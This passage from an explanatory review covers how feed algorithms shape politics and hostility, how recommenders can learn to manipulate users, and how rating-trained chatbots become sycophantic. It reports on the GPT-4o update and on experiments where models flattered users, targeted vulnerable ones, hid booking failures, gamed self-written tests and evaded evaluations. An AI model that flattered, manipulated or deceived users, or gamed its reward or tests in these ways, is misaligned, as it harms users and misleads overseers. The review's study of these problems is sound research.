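Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on all outcomes except partisanship and polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effects. In the raw data, 25.2 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

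Posts by news organisations made up 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7 per cent of the chronological one, while posts by political activists made up 27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed. People noticed new accounts in that feed and followed some of them. At the end of the study, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had not switched.

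Gauthier and colleagues then checked whether these choices would affect what people saw without the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, they looked at each person's chronological feed, including for people who had been using the algorithmic feed. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed had about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

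This would explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Long-time users had presumably already followed accounts it showed them, and they did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed during the experiment, so they kept seeing posts from the accounts that had engaged them.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers assigned the new feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original ones. Those who had chosen a chronological feed may have cared more about control, for example, and reacted differently to new content. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded traits could still explain it. The experiment did not separate the effect of new follows on people's opinions from the effect of the ranked posts themselves. It also did not track whether the new follows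 led the algorithm to suggest more accounts of the same kind, which would make the loop grow.

The concern is that ranking can change people's politics as a side effect. A move to the right is not in itself a harm, and an algorithm that promoted different posts might move opinion to the left. Engagement may not be the whole cause. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk already owned X at the time. However, earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

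### Why Meta's experiments found no effect on attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the change substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms and altered what they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes after three months. Companion experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises those results as null too. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the findings to show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing feeds.

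These results are compatible with those of the experiment on X. Meta's chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. If Facebook's users had already built their networks of friends, pages and groups with the algorithm's help, a chronological feed would still have drawn on those networks. A null result from switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't show that switching it on had no effect. Neither experiment found a change in polarisation.

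Gauthier and colleagues point to another experiment that fits this account, in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking, so past follows can't sustain the effect.

But persistence may not be the only reason for the difference. The ranking on Facebook and Instagram showed people less political and untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, while the ranking on X promoted political posts. Switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it might therefore have shifted attitudes differently than on X, or not at all. The Meta experiments also left everyone else on the ranked feed, so they could not show how opinion would have changed if ranking had never influenced what other people posted.

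### Hostile posts, feelings and time spent

Some evidence links hostile posts directly to people's feelings about their political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some participants and inserted more of them for others.

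Participants rated their warmth towards people in the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than their control group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, while those who saw 23 per cent more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American animosity. The estimates are imprecise, and the 2.1-degree change could be as small as 0.15 degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry, and those who saw more felt angrier, by about 5 points out of 100, but these differences had disappeared in the survey after the experiment.

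Gauthier and colleagues switched users between X's own feeds and found no change in polarisation after seven weeks. Switching feeds changes news, entertainment and politics all at once, and probably changes exposure to hostility much less than the intervention by Piccardi and colleagues, which removed almost all of one kind of post and left the rest alone. Hostile posts can therefore affect feelings even if X's algorithm, taken as a whole, did not measurably do so.

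Piccardi and colleagues' data also suggest that engagement ranking need not favour hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Reordering the feed had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although the small differences were in the expected direction.

A longer experiment did find that hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen participants for six weeks. A co-author's ProMarket article, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), defines toxic as rude, disrespectful or hostile and gives the number of participants as 742. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from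 them spent less time on the platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. They also spent more time on other social media that the extension did not filter. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which increased their engagement.

Differences between the two experiments could explain the results. Rudeness can occur in posts on any topic, while Piccardi and colleagues dealt only with posts about politics. They also moved posts lower in the feed, where readers who kept scrolling could still find them, and ran their experiment for one week instead of six.

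In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) warn against treating a rise in engagement as a rise in welfare. In their model, a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content, such as toxic posts, if it leads users to stay longer. A platform funded by subscriptions lacks this incentive because the harm reduces what users will pay, unless they stay because everyone else is there.

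One remedy is to abandon personalised ranking altogether, but this can greatly reduce use of the platform. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, some of whom received random posts instead of a ranked feed. Those users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 per cent, but their use of the platform fell by 35 per cent. Much of the fall in exposure may therefore have come from people watching less.

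### What people learn to post

Ranking could also change the supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, that people who post learn from this what will spread, and that the information available to everybody gradually changes as a result. This could happen even if ranked feeds had no direct effect on their readers' beliefs. The article is a commentary and does not measure the change.

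Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* that an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress found far more engagement with partisan attacks than with posts about legislative achievements. Some of that engagement would exist without ranking, because followers may enjoy attacks. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the median post in X's algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Part of that gap is circular, since the algorithm picks posts that people are likely to like and then shows them to more people. An author who sees only the total number of likes can't tell how many are due to the ranking.

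In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts from participants made the participants' own posts less toxic. If seeing more toxic posts also makes people write more of them, a ranking that shows people more toxic posts will increase the number written, and those can then appear in other people's feeds. The experiment changed what people read, not the likes and replies they received. It therefore supports a loop in which users copy or answer what they see, but leaves open whether they adapt to what the algorithm rewards.

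To test that second possibility, researchers would need to follow creators before and after a change in ranking, or randomly vary the audience that different kinds of posts receive. The congressional analysis shows that attacks get more engagement, but not that politicians attack more often as a result. The mix of posts could also change without any creators learning what gets attention, if those who get little of it stop posting.

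A change in supply would also distort comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose that 10 per cent of all posts are hostile, and that ranking makes hostile posts one and a half times as common in a feed. People with a ranked feed see 15 per cent hostile posts, and people with a chronological feed see 10 per cent. If creators respond until 20 per cent of all posts are hostile, the figures become 30 and 20 per cent. An experiment at that point would measure the effect of ranking as 10 percentage points, although ranking would have added 20 points to the ranked feed and 10 to the chronological feed used as the control.

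## Recommenders that score better by changing their users

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like. It can also do so by making its user base easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For example, its recommendations may narrow people's interests or drive away those with unusual tastes.

Every recommender probably changes its users a little. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, for example, the algorithm led people to follow new accounts. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm promoted those accounts because the follows would raise its later score. But if a change in users raises the score, training may strengthen the recommender behaviour that caused the change.

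### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

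If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. This incentive may be hidden from a myopic learner, which trains only to improve its immediate score. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but the learner might still not pursue it because working out which articles drive people away is too hard. Even if the incentive stays hidden, the recommender can still drive users away by accident.

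### A prediction that pays off one step later

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it or because the task is difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers, A and B, at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. B always has a variance of 1. A has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero.

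If σ² is 1, for example, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for B has an error of about 1.25 on B but none on A after the first step. It has the lower total error, although its predictions for B are worse. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting about zero.

Ordinary training passes the test because, after each step, it adjusts each prediction to reduce that step's error, which pulls the prediction for B towards zero. The benefit on A arrives one step later, and the training method does not credit the earlier prediction for it.

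Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the size of each update. It trains many learners in parallel and compares their latest scores at regular intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly alters the settings of all the learners. The loss function, which measures the error, stays the same. But a learner whose prediction for B happens to exceed 0.5 has less error on A at the time of the comparison, so the outer loop tends to copy it.

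Learners often failed the test when the population was large. A larger population is more likely to contain such an outlier, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. A company that tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement runs a similar outer loop, even if each recommender is myopic.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the past

In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

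| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that always defects ends up with −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The agents train only on their immediate reward, so they should defect. Cooperation here stands for giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender might by changing its users, so it is not the better behaviour despite its name.

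Agents passed with ordinary myopic training but often failed with the outer loop, even when the loop compared them after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier choice. An agent that switches to defection gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 in each later round, so the outer loop soon favours the cooperators.

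Krueger and colleagues showed in a control experiment that this correlation can cause failures without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. Because the agent mostly repeated its choices, its estimate for cooperating came mainly from rounds with a reward of 0, and its estimate for defecting came mainly from rounds with a reward of −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up mostly cooperating. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, but it shows that setting a learner to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

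### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, it improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, not its own, so cooperating gives it no advantage over a defector in the outer loop.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

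### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and chooses one for the top position. That type of user then becomes more interested in that kind of article, and more or less likely to return depending on how much it liked the article.

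Users therefore change under any recommender in this simulation. The experiment tested whether the outer loop, which selected recommenders for accuracy, would increase the change, and it did. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, both the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

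More accurate recommenders might change users more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed users more than those trained without it. Below 60 per cent, they changed users less, perhaps because they were not accurate enough to benefit from the effect. The results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than people's interests.

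Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. It works in the unit tests because the copies remain interchangeable, but the simulated audiences came to differ, so good predictions for one could be bad for another. Without an outer loop, moving recommenders between audiences mainly made learning harder. On a real platform, users in different groups also influence each other, which would violate the method's assumption that the copies are separate.

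### User tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, so it can reveal these incentives without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "user tampering" for cases in which a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. It calls tampering learnable if changing a user's opinions could raise later rewards. A system exploits tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

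In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender chooses 30 political posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a left- or right-wing user more likely to click on posts from their own side. The researchers based this rule on field studies of social media but greatly simplified it.

The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Suppose that seeing five right-wing posts would raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 60 per cent. Showing those five posts instead of left-wing ones loses 1.5 expected clicks. The higher click rate then adds 3 expected clicks over the next 15 left-wing posts, for a net gain of 1.5, but only 1 over the next five, for a net loss of 0.5.

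The trained recommender followed this pattern except with the centrist, whose opinions it could not shift. It first tested each user's leanings, then showed mostly posts from the other side, and spent roughly the second half showing posts the user now agreed with more strongly. It did the same with users who were not in its training.

A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Even so, the reinforcement learning system learned to tamper with its users each time it was trained. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning can find such a strategy when one exists, but the researchers designed the simulated users to make tampering possible.

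### Estimating the change before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking a recommender before deployment to see how it would change its users' preferences. These changes are called induced preference shifts.

The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to infer each person's preferences from this history and to predict how those preferences will change. Engineers then let a new recommender choose items for simulated users, feed the users' predicted choices back into the network, and repeat this to see how the users' preferences change over time.

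The researchers compare the result with two "safe shifts". In one, the person's initial preferences stay the same. In the other, they change as they would if the person saw random items, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural development. The researchers then use each set of preferences to score the items the person chose under the new recommender. The score is low if the person would have disliked those items without the recommender's influence. Adding both scores to the training objective penalises recommenders that cause large shifts.

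The table shows the results in a simulation where the true preferences were known.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users chose items that they would, on balance, have disliked without its influence. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30 per cent and largely avoided such shifts in preference. The penalised recommenders were trained on the two safety scores, so their better scores are not independent evidence that users were better off.

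A real platform can't observe preferences directly and would have to rely on the network's estimates. In the simulation, the penalised long-term recommender ranked above the unpenalised one on both the estimates and the true figures, but the estimates understated the harm done by the unpenalised one. Its estimated value by natural preferences was 2.05, while the true value was −1.09. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

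### Which changes count as harm

People's tastes change throughout their lives, and a good teacher or newspaper changes them on purpose, so it is hard to tell when a recommender's influence is harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The recommender receives a reward of −100 for his first reaction and +100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it gains by converting him. Bob would have objected to this beforehand, although he approves of it afterward.

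The paper compares eight standards for judging a system's effect on a person and finds a weakness in each.

| What the standard uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Their initial preferences | Can prevent them from changing their minds |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
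| Their current preferences, with a ban on influencing them | May leave the system little it can do |
| Their immediate reaction | Can favour clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it |
| All the preferences they could come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the system did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

A system that acts on people's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. For example, Derek is a person whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and would keep him at it after he came to hate the life and wanted to stop.

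A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), accepts that systems will influence people and limits how much. It limits the change in preferences at each step and in total, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. This would catch large or sudden shifts without anyone having to specify the correct preferences. But somebody still has to choose the baseline and the limits, and a small change for the worse could fall within those limits. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting.

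Researchers can establish that a system exploits its influence without any of these standards. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system does this when its recommendations would be different if they had no effect on opinions. Researchers can check this in a simulation by switching the effect off, but a platform can't do that with real users.

### Removing the gain from later effects

Myopic training gives a recommender no credit for later rewards, so it has less incentive to influence users in ways that take several steps to raise its score. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that myopic training can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust in the platform later, and only a system with a longer horizon would account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

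A narrower approach removes credit only for effects that come from changing users' preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested this in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, and users' preferences changed less by the end of training.

All of these simulations are toy settings from before 2025. Since then, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have tested a form of myopic training on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow:

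r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead credits each action with

r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's immediate approval.

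In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and the researchers scored the program with the model's own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but very easy tests. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

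The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after the action, the unwanted strategies returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied approval from a trained model in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5 per cent of cases, and MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath's best trained overseer also prevented it, but the agent did the task properly in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath used far less training than the original study, which may explain much of the gap.

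MONA has not solved the recommender problem. Its experiments include no users whose preferences change, and it can't prevent harm that earns reward within a single step, such as clickbait or a flattering answer from a chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems because it can reduce performance. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that a company could undo MONA's protection by picking whichever MONA-trained recommender retained the most users.

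### Recommenders trained for long-term value

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that many commercial recommenders still train on short-term measures such as the chance of a click. Some large platforms, however, now train for longer-term results. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify system that recommends podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners and aims to increase their listening over months. The system substantially improved long-term results in A/B tests. Spotify's approach includes a "stickiness" model that forecasts how strong a habit someone will form with a particular show.

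Pinterest trained a recommender to bring people back to items they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning recommender with one that optimised only for immediate responses, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent with reinforcement learning, but that system planned only within a single session.

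These gains show that training for later rewards improves results on the companies' own measures. Higher engagement could come from better matches or from changes in users, and engagement figures alone aren't enough to tell which. A listening habit is a change in behaviour, and many listeners may welcome it.

Other experiments suggest that users do adapt to recommenders. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) tested a system that relied less on people's latest activity. Its benefits grew over the four-week test, which the researchers took as a sign that users were changing in response. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a YouTube experiment in which more varied recommendations increased the number of daily viewers, and the increase kept growing over more than four months.

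*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that shows how a recommender can learn from an attempt to reduce its use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a campaign showed a randomly chosen group of users promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

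Luo and colleagues conclude that the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had rarely tested, and that the recommender then showed people more related content. If they are right, the recommender discovered an existing taste rather than creating one, so this was not user tampering. The feeds changed as this explanation predicts. But the experiment randomised who saw the reminders, not whether the recommender learned from them, so it can't fully separate the algorithm's response from a lasting change in the users.

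## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. If a company trains on these clicks, the answers people see today shape the ratings that train the next version. The main worry about this loop is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. A flattering answer can get a thumbs-up immediately, so the loop can do harm without the long-term planning that led some simulated recommenders to manipulate their users.

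### From a click to a reward signal

A chatbot is a language model. Engineers train it first to predict text in a huge collection of documents, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

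Users click to rate answers they have already read, but reinforcement learning needs scores for new answers. Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its predictions as the reward.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and helpfulness and has a 50 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and has a 90 per cent chance. If users' ratings have weight w in the reward and the accuracy and helpfulness score has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's expected reward is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w and the flattering answer's is 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w.

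| Weight of ratings | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Flattery wins once the weight passes about 0.43. Two changes that each added 0.15 to a starting weight of 0.20 would seem harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would reverse the ranking. (All these numbers are invented.)

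*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why ratings can favour the worse answer. Users like having their views confirmed. They rate an answer straight away, but the damage from bad advice may take weeks to appear. They also can't see everything the chatbot did, so they may give a good rating for a task it never completed. As with engagement on social media, the company records users' immediate reactions, not what they would say on reflection.

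It is less clear how much of today's sycophancy comes from this kind of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some forms grow stronger after training on human preferences, but that the evidence is mostly observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

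The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further. The company called this explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

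Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

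The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice has not improved.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The harmful behaviour therefore appeared after a single round of training on the new signal. If OpenAI had kept the update and continued training on clicks, the next round would have included ratings of the more flattering answers, but the update was rolled back before the effect of this could be observed.

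OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It did not promise to stop using ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

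### Repeated training on simulated users

The incident showed one round of the loop. Williams and colleagues had already studied repeated rounds in an experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which marked especially good or bad conversations. The researchers trained the model on these marks, using a method designed for good-or-bad labels, and then started the next round with the new model.

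The experiment covered four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
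| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original model rarely did most of these things, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned it. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so the model didn't need to plan far ahead.

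In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a population in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged those wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

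A chatbot can get a higher average rating by encouraging harmful behaviour only in the users who respond well to it. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement raises their chance of giving a thumbs-up from 30 to 90 per cent but lowers everyone else's from 80 to 20 per cent. A model that always gives sound advice gets a thumbs-up 79 per cent of the time, one that always encourages harm gets it 21 per cent of the time, and one that encourages harm only in the vulnerable users gets it 80.2 per cent of the time. Targeting therefore improves on sound advice by just over one percentage point, so a company watching the average might see nothing unusual.

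Standard tests often missed the change as well. After training, the models' scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test often stayed close to the original model's, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2 per cent had done so, the scores were the same as the original model's. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training, in some runs as much as three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, which could make a harmful model look safe. The second was to use another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users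 out of their trips, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the bad behaviour, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

The researchers prompted a trained therapy model to reason in writing before it answered, but this did not prevent the harm either. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

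The main objection is that no real person rated anything. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad answers, and they concede that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of users behaving this way is enough to produce the result. They also argue that repeating the experiment with real people would be very costly and might be unethical, and they cite a separate study in which training on human evaluations taught models to mislead real evaluators. The reply is persuasive that targeting is possible, but it doesn't show how often real users give such ratings, or whether those ratings would outweigh the many other parts of a commercial reward signal.

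### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

Experiments with real people show that many favour agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version later rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

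In a related experiment, participants read advice about an imagined dispute and learned that it came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but sycophantic advice influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect them from its influence.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version, because people who are told they behaved badly may apologise more and like the chatbot less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with a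 sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral version. The two teams asked different questions, but this result suggests that Cheng and colleagues' experiment may overstate the effect of agreement alone.

Users still preferred agreement in a fairer comparison, in which Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A preference model trained on such choices would learn to reward responses that make users feel understood.

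The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This difference would not have been visible in thumbs-up ratings given at the end of a conversation. The effect is small, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement was likely to be unwise.

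People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants preferred a model's original answers to those of a retrained version when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

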